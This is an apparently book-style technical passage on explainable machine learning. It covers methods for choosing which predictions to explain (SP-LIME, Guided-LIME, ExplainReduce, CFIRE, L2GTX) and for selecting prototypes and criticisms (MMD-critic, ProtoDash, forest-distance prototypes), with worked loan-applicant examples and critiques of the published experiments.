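An analyst with time to read ten explanations has to decide which of the lender's 50,000 predictions to explain. Ribeiro and colleagues call this decision the pick step, and they call the number of explanations a person is willing to read the budget, $B$. The analyst could pick using only the raw data and the predictions, but Ribeiro and colleagues prefer to use the explanations, partly because people in an earlier study had examined many of a text classifier's mistakes without noticing that its training data was seriously flawed. That is a good reason to show people explanations but a weaker one for using them to choose the records, since the analyst could choose the records in some other way and explain them afterwards.

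### SP-LIME: picking from a matrix of explanations

SP-LIME (submodular pick LIME) first runs LIME on every candidate. It puts the sizes of the resulting weights, without their signs, into a matrix $W$ with a row for each instance and a column for each attribute. It then gives each attribute $j$ an importance,

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_{ij}}.$$

Because of the square root, an attribute that appears with the same weight in four times as many explanations gets only twice the importance. The coverage of a set $V$ of instances is the total importance of the attributes that appear in at least one of their explanations:

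$$c(V, W, I) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\exists\, i \in V : W_{ij} > 0\bigr]\, I_j.$$

The aim is to find the set of at most $B$ instances with the highest coverage. Here is an invented matrix for four applicants, with a budget of two:

| | Income | Debt ratio | Loan duration | Savings | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Cleo | 0 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.25 |
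| Dev | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Column total | 1.44 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Importance | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

Ana's explanation covers income, debt ratio and loan duration, which are worth 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.9. Cleo's is worth 2.2, Dev's 2.1 and Ben's 1.8, so SP-LIME picks Ana first. It then compares only what each remaining applicant would add. Dev adds nothing, because Ana's explanation already includes both of his attributes. Cleo adds age, worth 0.5, and Ben adds savings, worth 0.6. SP-LIME picks Ben and stops with a coverage of 3.5.

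Ben and Cleo would be a better pair, because together they cover all five attributes, for a total of 4.0. SP-LIME does not find this pair because it is greedy, meaning that it makes the best single addition at each step and never undoes an earlier choice. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly for every large matrix.

The greedy method does come with a guarantee, which depends on coverage being submodular: an instance adds at least as much to a small set as to any larger set that contains it. Suppose that the best $B$ instances have coverage $c^*$ and the greedy set has reached $c$ so far. Adding all of the best $B$ instances would raise the coverage to at least $c^*$, so at least one of them must add $(c^* - c)/B$ or more by itself. The greedy step adds at least that much. Each step therefore closes at least $1/B$ of the remaining gap, and after $B$ steps

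$$c \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{B}\right)^{B}\right) c^* \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) c^* \approx 0.63\, c^*.$$

With a budget of two, the bound is 75%. Ana and Ben reach 87.5%.

The guarantee applies to the coverage score, which ignores a lot of information. A weight of 0.01 covers an attribute as fully as a weight of 0.5. The matrix also drops the signs, so if age counts in favour of one applicant and against another, showing both does not increase the coverage of age. If the lender's model has 20 attributes and each explanation lists ten, two applicants may cover them all, and adding any other applicant in the remaining eight places would then leave the score unchanged. This matters less for text, where a classifier may use thousands of words.

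SP-LIME also inherits LIME's instability, which Knab and colleagues list among LIME's main problems. Suppose a second run gives savings a weight of zero in Ben's explanation and changes nothing else. Ben's explanation then adds no features to those in Ana's, so SP-LIME picks Cleo instead.

### What SP-LIME costs and how it compares with random picks

The larger practical problem is the time and computation needed to explain every candidate before choosing any. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, calls this a major challenge. Ribeiro and colleagues needed just under three seconds on a laptop to explain each prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees, using 5,000 altered copies of the input. At that rate, explaining 50,000 applications would take about 42 hours and 250 million queries, and the analyst would then read only ten of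 the explanations.

The extra work helped in their simulated experiment. They trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1% on validation data but by at least 5% on test data. They planted ten artificial attributes that correlated with the class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. A simulated user distrusted every planted attribute that appeared in the explanations shown, then chose the forest with fewer suspect predictions. Over 800 runs, the user chose the forest that was more accurate on test data more often with SP-LIME than with LIME explanations of random instances, particularly when seeing only a few explanations.

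They repeated the comparison with people. Participants saw six documents and chose between two classifiers that separated Christian from atheist newsgroup posts. One classifier scored 94.0% on the original test data but only 57.3% on new web pages. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the test data and 69.0% on the new pages. With random documents, 75% of participants chose the one that did better on the new pages, and with SP-LIME's picks considerably more did. In another experiment, participants deleted words they thought a classifier should ignore. Over three rounds, they deleted an average of 200 words with SP-LIME and 157 with random picks, and the retrained classifiers improved more with SP-LIME.

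These comparisons allow the same amount of the reader's time for both methods, but the methods use very different amounts of computing. Random picking requires computing only the explanations that people will see.

Two other studies compare the same kinds of selection without human participants. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) replaces LIME's weights with rules that are meant to be sufficient for a prediction, and tests them on income and hospital readmission data. For a given precision, submodular picks covered far more predictions than random ones. *Optimal Piecewise Local-Linear Approximations* (2018) measures the spread of the picks by the average distance from each chosen instance to its nearest chosen neighbour. Submodular pick gave slightly more varied explanations than random selection (0.63 against 0.60) but less varied instances (3.20 against 3.75). An analyst who wants the ten applicants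 themselves to differ may therefore do better with random selection than with SP-LIME.

### Guided-LIME: a shortlist from the data

Guided-LIME tries to avoid explaining everybody. Sangroya and colleagues, who had earlier used concept lattices to explain a diabetes classifier, use a lattice here to draw up a shortlist for SP-LIME. The procedure has six steps:

1. Turn every attribute of the training data into a yes-or-no attribute.
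2. Build the concept lattice.
3. Extract rules among the attributes, sort them by the percentage of cases in which they hold, and keep the top $k$.
4. Check each instance against each rule and rank the instances by the rules they follow.
5. Take the top instances for each rule and remove redundant ones.
6. Give the remaining instances to SP-LIME, which explains them and picks the final set.

The first five steps of the procedure never query the model. They are at step 1 on the scale of access, or at step 2 if the lattice includes the true class. The paper leaves this unclear, but it lists the diagnosis among the attributes of its heart data. SP-LIME then picks from explanations, which puts the whole procedure at step 4 on the scale, though only the shortlist has to be explained.

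Anyone reproducing the shortlist would have to make several decisions themselves. Sangroya and colleagues describe their conversion to yes-or-no attributes as ad hoc and mention a more formal alternative they did not use. They set $k$ by trial for each dataset and do not report the values. They also give no formula for redundancy or coverage and do not say how many instances they passed to SP-LIME.

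It is also unclear whether an instance follows a rule when it doesn't meet the rule's condition. In the animal table, the penguin breaks the rule "lives in water, therefore breathes in water". The bat doesn't live in water, so it logically obeys the rule but hardly illustrates it. If such cases count, a rule that holds without exception gives every instance the same mark and cannot rank them. Since the method prioritises the rules with the highest percentages, most of its rules would be nearly useless for ranking. If only instances that live and breathe in water count, like the shark, the ranking is more informative but still puts the penguin last. Either way, the shortlist favours records that fit the common patterns over exceptions.

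### Fewer noise attributes at the top

Sangroya and colleagues tested Guided-LIME with random forests on three public datasets: Iris (150 flowers), Heart Disease (303 patients) and Adult (30,000 or 48,000 census records labelled by income; the paper gives both figures). They mainly compared Guided-LIME with a version of SP-LIME that starts from a random sample.

In the first test, they added 25% more attributes, filled with random values, and counted how often one of these noise attributes came first or second in an explanation. The average count over 100 runs was lower for Guided-LIME than for random SP-LIME on all three datasets.

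That may be an improvement. But a random forest can learn accidental patterns in noise, especially from as few as 150 records. If this forest did so, an explanation that ranks noise highly is accurate. The simulated test by Ribeiro and colleagues was meant to make the planted attributes visible, so a selection that hid them would have failed. Sangroya and colleagues could have checked whether their forest relied on noise by shuffling each noise attribute and measuring how much the forest's predictions changed.

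The baseline, random SP-LIME, is another difficulty. The Guided-LIME paper describes it as drawing points from a Gaussian distribution and ignoring the correlations between attributes. If this is literally true, the baseline explained invented records, such as flowers with impossible proportions, while Guided-LIME explained real ones. Some of Guided-LIME's advantage might then come from using real records, which a plain random sample of the training data would also provide.

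### Calibration as a measure of closeness

The second test compares calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To measure this, researchers divide $n$ predictions into ranges of confidence $R_1, R_2, \ldots$ and compare the average confidence in each range with the accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap and the maximum calibration error is the largest:

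$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|R_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(R_m) - \text{conf}(R_m)\bigr|, \qquad \text{MCE} = \max_m \bigl|\text{acc}(R_m) - \text{conf}(R_m)\bigr|.$$

Sangroya and colleagues assume that a surrogate approximates the black box better when its calibration error is closer to the black box's. This table shows the difference between the two errors, calculated from the raw errors they report, so smaller is better. "All" means they gave SP-LIME every instance, which they tried only without noise attributes.

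| Dataset | Noise added | ECE, guided | ECE, random | ECE, all | MCE, guided | MCE, random | MCE, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Yes | 0.004 | 0.020 | – | 0.185 | 0.241 | – |
| Adult | No | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.003 | 0.163 | 0.029 | 0.154 |
| Heart | Yes | 0.018 | 0.067 | – | 0.057 | 0.102 | – |
| Heart | No | 0.040 | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.135 | 0.206 | 0.384 |
| Iris | Yes | 0.064 | 0.073 | – | 0.004 | 0.129 | – |
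| Iris | No | 0.032 | 0.042 | 0.007 | 0.125 | 0.272 | 0.274 |

Guided-LIME is closer to the black box than random SP-LIME on expected error in all six comparisons, though the margin is only 0.004 on Heart Disease without noise. It is closer on maximum error in five of the six. The exception is Adult without noise, where random SP-LIME is much closer (0.029 against 0.163). The paper's conclusion that Guided-LIME is closer on both measures leaves out this exception.

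Explaining every instance gives the closest expected error on all three datasets, so the shortlist seems to lose something. But it also gives the furthest maximum error on Heart Disease and Iris. The maximum depends on a single range of confidence, though, which in Iris, with only 150 flowers, might contain just a few predictions. None of the figures has an error bar. The two surrogates' expected errors on Adult are also the same to three decimal places with and without noise attributes, which is odd if the researchers added the attributes and reran everything.

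More fundamentally, two models can have the same calibration error and disagree about most cases. If a black box and a surrogate each decide ten applications, making each decision with 60% confidence, and each gets six right, both have a calibration error of zero. But if the black box is wrong about applicants 1 to 4 and the surrogate about applicants 5 to 8, they disagree about eight of the ten. A surrogate that makes the same ten decisions as the black box, but with 90% confidence, never disagrees with it and yet has a calibration error of 0.3. That difference from the black box is larger than any expected-error distance in the table.

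The paper also does not explain how it combines a few local linear models, each fitted around one instance, into a single classifier that assigns a confidence to every record. A more direct test would use the selected explanations to predict the black box's outputs on new records and count the errors.

### ExplainReduce: keeping the explanations that predict best

*ExplainReduce* builds that kind of test into the selection. It treats each local explanation $g_i$ as a small predictive model and measures how well it predicts the black box's output $\hat{y}_j$ for every other instance $x_j$, using a loss $\ell$. A set $S$ of explanations covers an instance if at least one of them predicts its output to within a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

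$$C(S, \varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\,\Bigl|\bigl\{\,j : \min_{i \in S} \ell(g_i(x_j), \hat{y}_j) \le \varepsilon\,\bigr\}\Bigr|.$$

SP-LIME covers attributes, whereas ExplainReduce's formula covers instances. If age helps one applicant and hurts another, their explanations may be redundant under SP-LIME, but both are useful to ExplainReduce because neither surrogate would predict the other applicant's result well. ExplainReduce can aim for the highest coverage, the lowest average loss, or a balance of the two. The greedy method has the same 63% guarantee for all three targets as it has for SP-LIME, but it does much better in practice. When choosing five explanations out of 100 on four datasets small enough to find the true optimum, it achieved 97% to 99% of the best possible coverage on average.

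They tested the method on twelve datasets with several kinds of black box and explainer. On most of them, about five explanations chosen from 500 predicted the black box's outputs on unseen records roughly as well as all 500, and better than randomly chosen ones. The balanced version matched or beat SP-LIME's selection. Both take only seconds once the explanations exist.

The results on Adult are less encouraging. For unseen people, a single linear model fitted to the whole dataset predicted the black box's outputs better than even the full set of local explanations, although the linear model came within the tolerance for only about 60% of the records. This may be because ExplainReduce gives a new record the explanation assigned to its nearest neighbour in the training data, and the black box might treat two people differently even when their ages, jobs and marital statuses are similar.

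The most useful finding for an analyst with a limited budget is that ExplainReduce does not need an explanation for every record. When its developers varied the number of randomly drawn explanations available before the reduction, the loss on unseen records soon levelled off as the number grew. They therefore use 500 by default, even for a dataset of 266,421 particle jets. This means that the choice of which records to explain is independent of the model, and only the choice of which explanations to keep uses the explanations. SP-LIME could also start from a random sample, as it does in the Guided-LIME experiments. ExplainReduce adds evidence, from a direct measure of fidelity, that doing so reduces fidelity only a little.

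### CFIRE and L2GTX

*CFIRE* turns local explanations into rules. For each predicted class, it finds the attributes that matter in each instance's explanation, then the combinations of attributes that often matter together (the closed frequent itemsets of the previous section). For each combination, it draws the smallest box around the instances where those attributes matter, such as an amount between 1,250 and 8,500 and a recency between 1 and 4. If the box also contains instances the model puts in other classes, a decision tree divides it into smaller boxes. Finally, a greedy step chooses a small set of boxes that together cover the class.

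Its developers trained 50 neural networks on each of 14 datasets, 700 in all. They gave the method about a tenth of each dataset in most cases, between 36 and 1,975 instances, and explained each instance with three explainers. One explainer, Integrated Gradients, uses the network's gradients, so the version that uses it is at step 5 on the scale.

The rules agreed well with most of the networks. Their average F1 score, which combines how often the rules match the network's prediction with how many instances they cover, ranged from 0.41 on the hardest dataset to 0.96 on the easiest. CFIRE failed to produce usable rules for every class for only 13 of the 700 networks. Anchors, an older method that searches for a rule around each instance, failed for 564 when limited to about the same number of rules. Without the limit, Anchors failed for only 65 and had higher F1 and precision than CFIRE on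 eight of the 14 datasets, but it needed 2.2 times as many rules on average. CFIRE was also usually much faster. On a set of emails with 57 attributes, it took about three minutes, while Anchors took more than two hours.

However, the rules depend on the explainer. For one network that predicts whether people will donate blood, the rules based on LIME use the time since the last donation to identify donors, while the rules based on Integrated Gradients use it to identify non-donors. Both sets have an F1 score of about 0.90. A high score therefore shows that the rules predict the network's answers, but not which attributes the network uses. Of the 696 networks that at least one explainer could handle, only 120 had one explainer that was best on every measure. If an analyst selects predictions by their explanations, the selection also depends on which explainer she chose.

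*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) adapts SP-LIME to time series, such as heartbeats and engine noise. The method first draws a random sample of 15 or 30 series from each class, for a total of 30 to 90. A local explainer describes each prediction in terms of events, such as a rising stretch or a peak. The method merges similar events across series and treats each merged group as an attribute. It then chooses series using SP-LIME's importance formula and greedy selection, and summarises the typical timing and size of the events in the chosen series.

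Mekonnen and colleagues report a "global faithfulness" between 0.50 and 0.83 across six datasets and two types of network, and they stress that it hardly changes however aggressively they merge events. But this score is the average fit ($R^2$) of the local surrogates for the selected series, so it does not measure whether the final summary is faithful. They fit the surrogates before merging any events, so merging can affect the score only by changing which series the method selects.

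The selection can have little effect because they set the budget equal to the number of series sampled per class. With two classes, the method keeps half of what it has explained, and if it runs separately for each class, it keeps everything. They do not compare their selection with a random one.

### Comparing selections at equal cost

The methods differ most in what they do before computing any explanations:

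| Method | How it chooses what to explain | Local explanations computed |
|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME | Takes every candidate | One per candidate |
| Guided-LIME | Ranks instances by rules in the data | Not reported |
| ExplainReduce | Draws at random | 500 by default |
| CFIRE | Takes a held-out part of the data | 36 to 1,975 for each of three explainers |
| L2GTX | Draws at random within each class | 30 to 90 |

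None of these studies compares selection based only on the data with selection based on explanations, using the same number of queries for both. Guided-LIME comes closest, but it uses explanations in its last step. The numbers of queries are also very unequal in its comparison with the full dataset, and may be unequal in its comparison with a random sample. ExplainReduce has a suitable measure, the loss on unseen records, but its only data-based alternative is a random draw.

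A fair comparison would not be hard to set up. With 2.5 million queries, at 5,000 per explanation, an analyst could produce 500 explanations and use ExplainReduce to cut them to five. With the same number of queries, she could instead choose five applicants from the data alone and query the model on 500,000 altered copies of each, which should at least make the five explanations more stable. She could also keep ExplainReduce's second stage but replace the random 500 applicants with 500 chosen by clustering or by rules. Testing the explanations on unseen records would show whether using structure in the data helps at either stage. ExplainReduce's curves suggest that a better first stage would improve average loss only slightly, since a random sample already does so well.

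However, average loss is a poor guide to rare cases. A random sample of 500 has about a 74% chance of missing all thirty applicants whom the lender's model treats strangely. If it does, no later selection from the sample can recover them, even one based on the explanations. Missing them would barely change the average loss on unseen records, because the thirty make up only 0.06% of the file.

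## Choosing typical and atypical examples

A random draw will usually miss a group of thirty, so an analyst may prefer to choose records deliberately. She can look for prototypes, which each represent many other records, and criticisms, which the prototypes represent badly. She can find both using only the applications (step 1 on the scale), as long as she can measure how similar two applicants are.

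### Medoids

A simple way to find prototypes is k-medoids. The analyst chooses a distance $d$ and a number $k$, then looks for the $k$ records, called medoids, that minimise the total distance from every record to its nearest medoid:

$$f(\mathcal{P}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} d(x_i, p).$$

Finding the best set is slow, so programs usually build it greedily. The related method k-means describes each cluster by an average, and Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, point out that averages of texts or images may mean nothing. An average applicant could be 30% self-employed. A medoid is always a real record. (SHAP users also take medoids or k-means centres as background data.)

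Suppose four applicants earn 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 80,000, and the analyst wants one medoid. The total distance from 20,000 to the other incomes is 10,000 + 10,000 + 60,000 = 80,000. The total from 30,000 is also 80,000. Including the applicant who earns 80,000 therefore creates a tie in k-medoids between the middle of the main group (20,000) and its edge (30,000).

### Kernels and the maximum mean discrepancy

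A kernel $k(x, y)$ scores the similarity of two records and behaves mathematically like an inner product. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma \lVert x-y \rVert^2)$, gives 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart, faster for larger $\gamma$. With incomes measured in tens of thousands and $\gamma = \ln 2$, the kernel is $2^{-(x-y)^2}$, so a gap of 10,000 scores 1/2, a gap of 20,000 scores 1/16, and a gap of 50,000 scores almost 0.

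The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel to compare two samples. It is the largest difference between their averages over a class $\mathcal{H}$ of smooth functions that the kernel defines:

$$\text{MMD}(P, Q) = \sup_{h \in \mathcal{H},\, \lVert h \rVert \le 1} \bigl(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[h(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}[h(z)]\bigr).$$

Nobody has to search through the functions, because the square of the MMD between $n$ records $x_i$ and $m$ prototypes $z_j$ depends only on kernel scores:

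$$\text{MMD}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, z_j) + \frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(z_i, z_j).$$

The first term is fixed. The second rewards prototypes that resemble many records, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble each other. For the four applicants, the results are:

| Income | Average similarity to the file | MMD² as the only prototype | Witness once 20,000 is chosen |
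|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.391 | 0.602 | −0.109 |
| 20,000 | 0.500 | 0.383 | – |
| 30,000 | 0.391 | 0.602 | −0.109 |
| 80,000 | 0.250 | 0.883 | 0.250 |

The applicant on 20,000 gives the lowest MMD and is chosen first. There is no tie this time, because extra distance makes no difference once an applicant is far enough away to score zero. This effect matters more in a larger file. Suppose ten applicants earn each of the three lower incomes and one person earns 800,000. Both methods pick 20,000 first. For its second choice, k-medoids picks the person on 800,000, since this removes 780,000 from the total distance, while adding someone on 10,000 or 30,000 gives the lowest MMD.

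Whether this is an advantage depends on the purpose. *SPOT: A Framework for Selection of Prototypes using Optimal Transport* objects that the MMD gives the space of distributions a "flat" geometry. It proposes optimal transport instead, which measures how far one sample would have to move to become the other and so, unlike the MMD, distinguishes 80,000 from 800,000.

### MMD-critic

Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, argue that prototypes alone rarely convey a complicated dataset. Their method, MMD-critic, first chooses a set $S$ of prototypes by greedily maximising the part of the MMD that depends on them:

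$$J(S) = \frac{2}{n|S|}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j \in S} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{1}{|S|^2}\sum_{i,j \in S} k(x_i, x_j).$$

It then looks for criticisms with the witness function, which is, up to scale, the function $h$ that attains the maximum in the definition of the MMD:

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} k(x, x_j).$$

The witness is positive where records are more common in the data than among the prototypes, and negative where they are less common. In the last column of the table, it is largest for the applicant on 80,000, at 0.25, so that applicant becomes the first criticism.

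To choose a set $C$ of criticisms, the method greedily maximises $\sum_{l \in C} |w(x_l)| + \log\det K_{C}$, where $K_C$ is the table of kernel scores among the criticisms. The second term discourages the method from showing the same oddity twice. For two criticisms with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, so its logarithm is 0 if they have nothing in common, −0.29 if $s$ is 0.5, and minus infinity if they are identical.

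Because this formula takes the absolute value, it can select a typical person as a criticism. If the only prototype in the file of 31 earns 20,000, the other nine people on that income have a witness of about −0.35, because a single prototype greatly overstates how common 20,000 is. The last person, on 80,000, scores only 1/31, or 0.032. An analyst who asked for a criticism at this point would therefore get a typical applicant. The outlier has the largest score only after 10,000 and 30,000 have also become prototypes.

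Small groups have a similar problem. If no prototype is close to an isolated group, the group's witness value can be at most its share of the file, which is 0.0006 for thirty applicants in 50,000. With fifty prototypes, each stands for 2% of the file, so the set could easily overstate or understate some ordinary kind of borrower by more than 0.0006. The search for criticisms would then rank those ordinary borrowers ahead of the thirty applicants.

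The greedy search for prototypes comes with the same 63% guarantee as SP-LIME, but only if $J$ is submodular and never falls when the set grows. Jitkrittum (2017), in slides on *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, sets out conditions meant to ensure this. Every record must have the same similarity $k_*$ to itself, this must exceed its total similarity to all other records, and no two different records may have a similarity above

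$$\frac{k_*}{n^3 + 2n^2 - 2n - 3}.$$

For the four applicants the limit is 1/85, and the example exceeds it with similarity scores of 1/2. For 50,000 applicants the limit is about $8 \times 10^{-15}$. A kernel that narrow treats all applicants as unrelated, so they are almost equally typical and the choice of prototypes is nearly arbitrary. Even with four unrelated records, which meet the limit, the first step of the greedy search lowers the score, because any single prototype scores 2/4 − 1 = −0.5 and choosing nobody scores 0. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect the greedy search to work well, though it may do so in practice.

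### Tests on digits and on four people

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on handwritten digits by giving each new image the label of its nearest prototype. MMD-critic matched or outperformed k-medoids and an older prototype method, with the clearest advantage for the first few prototypes. They also tried a kernel that sets the similarity of images with different true labels to zero, which moves the selection to step 2. This kernel did slightly worse than the one without labels.

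They then ran a pilot study with photographs of animals. Each question showed six groups, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and asked which group a new photograph belonged to. Four men took part, each answering 21 questions, of which the first three were practice. Everyone saw groups presented in all four ways, in a balanced order:

| What participants saw of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
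|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Randomly chosen images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Guessing would be right about 17% of the time. Prototypes seem to have helped a good deal compared with random images. The evidence that criticisms helped is much weaker. If the 72 scored answers were split evenly among the four conditions, the 12.5-point gap amounts to about two answers. Criticisms also slowed people down. Jitkrittum lists the number of participants among the open questions about the paper. The study also didn't test examples from an ordinary outlier detector, which might have worked equally well.

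The task also had no black-box model for participants to understand. They learned what distinguishes kinds of fox, so their success is evidence that prototypes explain data. The researchers did use a neural network to measure similarity, comparing 2,048 numbers that it had computed for each photograph. *Data-Agnostic Pivotal Instances Selection for Decision-Making Models* (Cascione, Setzu and Guidotti, 2024) similarly uses pre-trained networks to select examples from text, images and time series. Examples selected this way are independent of the model being explained but still depend on how another model represents the data.

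### ProtoDash: weights, and prototypes for another dataset

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally. Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, give each prototype $z_j$ a weight $w_j \ge 0$ that shows how much of the data it represents, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i, x_j) - \frac{2}{n}\sum_j w_j \sum_i k(x_i, z_j) + \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j\, k(z_i, z_j).$$

At each step ProtoDash finds the candidate with the largest value of $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i k(x_i, z) - \sum_j w_j k(z_j, z)$, adds it, and recalculates all the weights. This is a weighted version of the witness function without the absolute value, so the next prototype is the candidate that the current prototypes underrepresent most. Among the four applicants, ProtoDash picks 20,000 with a weight of 0.5 and then 80,000 with a weight of 0.25, so the second prototype represents half as much of the file as the first.

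Gurumoorthy and colleagues use a weaker form of submodularity to prove a guarantee for any symmetric positive definite kernel, so the kernel no longer has to be extremely narrow. But the strength of the guarantee depends on the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel table, which approach zero when two records are almost identical. In a loan file with many near-duplicates, the guaranteed share of the best possible score could be close to zero.

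ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one dataset to represent another. The lender's analyst could use this to find past applicants who represent this quarter's applicants. In the main test on digits, Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose 200 prototypes from 1,500 images to represent a separate set of 5,420. When the second set contained every digit in equal numbers, ProtoDash classified it slightly less well than k-medoids. As they increased the share of one digit from 10% to 100%, ProtoDash improved greatly, while the competing methods hardly changed.

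That comparison is somewhat unfair, because k-medoids and MMD-critic chose their prototypes without considering the second set. The task also becomes trivial at the extreme, since if every image shows a 3 and ProtoDash picks only 3s, the nearest prototype must be right. Still, the experiment shows that the method adapts to its target, as an analyst would want.

A second experiment used data on about 80 million customers of a large retailer. ProtoDash chose 1.5 million regular customers who resembled members of the loyalty scheme, and a model trained on both groups predicted spending better than one trained on everybody. That is too many prototypes for anyone to read, but the retailer's experts looked at the 100 with the largest weights and found that 83 had joined the scheme the following year.

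### How the distance decides who is typical

The analyst has to choose a distance or kernel before she can use any of these methods to identify typical people. Suppose one applicant is 25 and earns 30,000, a second is 65 and earns 30,100, and a third is 26 and earns 31,000. If she measures age in years and income in single units of currency, the straight-line distance from the first applicant is about 108 to the second and 1,000 to the third. If she records income in thousands, the distances are 40 and 1.4. The change of units alone switches the 25-year-old's closest match from the 65-year-old to the 26-year-old.

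Putting all numerical attributes on the same scale solves this problem but does not help with categories. Somebody has to decide how many years of age are equivalent to the difference between employed and self-employed. The self-employed applicants under 25 may form a visible group if that difference counts for a lot, but they disappear among the other young applicants if it counts for little. *Overlooked and Underutilized*, a position paper on prototypes for tabular data by Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), mentions a standard remedy, the Heterogeneous Value Difference Metric, but describes it as limited. This metric treats two categories as close if they tend to have the same outcomes, so an analyst who adopts it starts using true labels at step 2, perhaps without noticing.

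The choice of prototypes also depends on the width of the kernel. If the similarity between two incomes halves at a gap of 100,000 instead of 10,000, the first prototype of the four incomes moves from 20,000 to 30,000, because a wide kernel favours the record closest to the overall average. Gurumoorthy and colleagues chose the width by cross-validation, which requires something to predict. An analyst with only inputs may have no obviously right width, so she would do well to try several and see which records are still chosen as prototypes.

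### Similarity according to labels or to a forest

A selection method can also use the true labels explicitly. Bien and Tibshirani's method, as described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), draws a ball of fixed radius around each candidate and counts the examples of the same class inside it. For example, a good prototype of a repaid loan has many other repaid loans around it and few defaults.

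Tan and colleagues use a random forest to measure distance. Each decision tree sends every record to one of its leaves, and the proximity of two records is the share of trees in which they reach the same leaf. Two applicants who share a leaf in 300 of 400 trees therefore have a proximity of 0.75. This measure handles categories without scaling and ignores differences that don't change which leaf a record reaches. If the trees all split at an income of 30,000, applicants earning 29,900 and 30,100 may be far apart, while those earning 60,000 and 600,000 may count as identical.

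If the forest is the black box, the selection happens at step 5, because the analyst needs to see the forest's leaves. If she trains her own forest on true outcomes to measure similarity, she is still at step 2.

Their method splits each class into smaller groups until every record is close enough to a prototype. They tested it by labelling new records according to the nearest prototype. The table shows the accuracy, with the number of prototypes in brackets:

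| Method | Iris flowers | Diabetes | Types of glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-medoids | 0.90 (9) | 0.75 (6) | 0.56 (18) |
| Covering balls, ordinary distance | 0.83 (8) | 0.76 (461) | 0.67 (27) |
| Covering balls, forest distance | 0.97 (26) | 0.75 (456) | 0.70 (119) |
| Tan and colleagues, threshold 0.1 | 0.93 (6) | 0.70 (8) | 0.47 (18) |

The covering balls did well on diabetes, but they summarised almost nothing, since their 461 prototypes were the entire training set. The forest distance did not reliably help. On glass, Tan and colleagues' own method was worse than k-medoids with the same number of prototypes, and they say that this needs more investigation. The test also compares answers with the true labels, so it does not show whether the prototypes describe the forest.

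Later work on tree-space prototypes measures this directly. SM-A repeatedly adds the medoid that most reduces the total forest distance, but the user has to choose how many to find. *A-PETE* (2024) chooses the number automatically. It starts with "phantom" prototypes at a distance of 1 from every record, adds real ones greedily, and uses a threshold on the relative improvement to decide when to stop. The phantoms give the search a starting score that new prototypes can only improve. The reduction in total distance is submodular, so the 63% guarantee applies here without special conditions on the data.

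Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, compare these two methods with G-KM, which finds a fixed number of medoids in each class. They measure fidelity, the share of unseen records for which the nearest prototype's label matches the forest's prediction:

| Dataset | G-KM | SM-A | A-PETE | Best of three simple models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Quality | 0.932 | 0.787 | 0.787 | 0.833 |
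| Australia Rain | 0.956 | 0.893 | 0.930 | 0.932 |
| Breast Cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.947 |
| Diabetes | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.903 | 0.890 |
| Passenger Satisfaction | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.913 |
| Wine Quality | 0.798 | 0.769 | 0.760 | 0.705 |

The simple models are naive Bayes, logistic regression and a decision tree, each trained to imitate the forest. G-KM comes first or ties for first on five of the six datasets, which suggests that giving every class its own prototypes helps. But the fidelity figures are reported without the number of prototypes each method used, so G-KM may have done better because it used more.

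These figures are also a flawed measure of an explanation's quality, because the test finds the nearest prototype by forest distance, which requires running each new record through the forest. The simple models use only the attributes, and a person would have only those too. Someone comparing an application with a few prototypes can't see which leaves they share and might well pick a different prototype as the closest.

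Comparisons across a wider range of methods are still rare. *From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) presents the ProtoScore scoring framework and tests it on a model-agnostic and a model-specific method for time series. ProtoScore averages several scores with equal weight, so the ranking depends partly on which properties its developers chose. One of those scores, compactness, was the same for every model because each produced four prototypes.

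### Matching parts of an instance and its prototype

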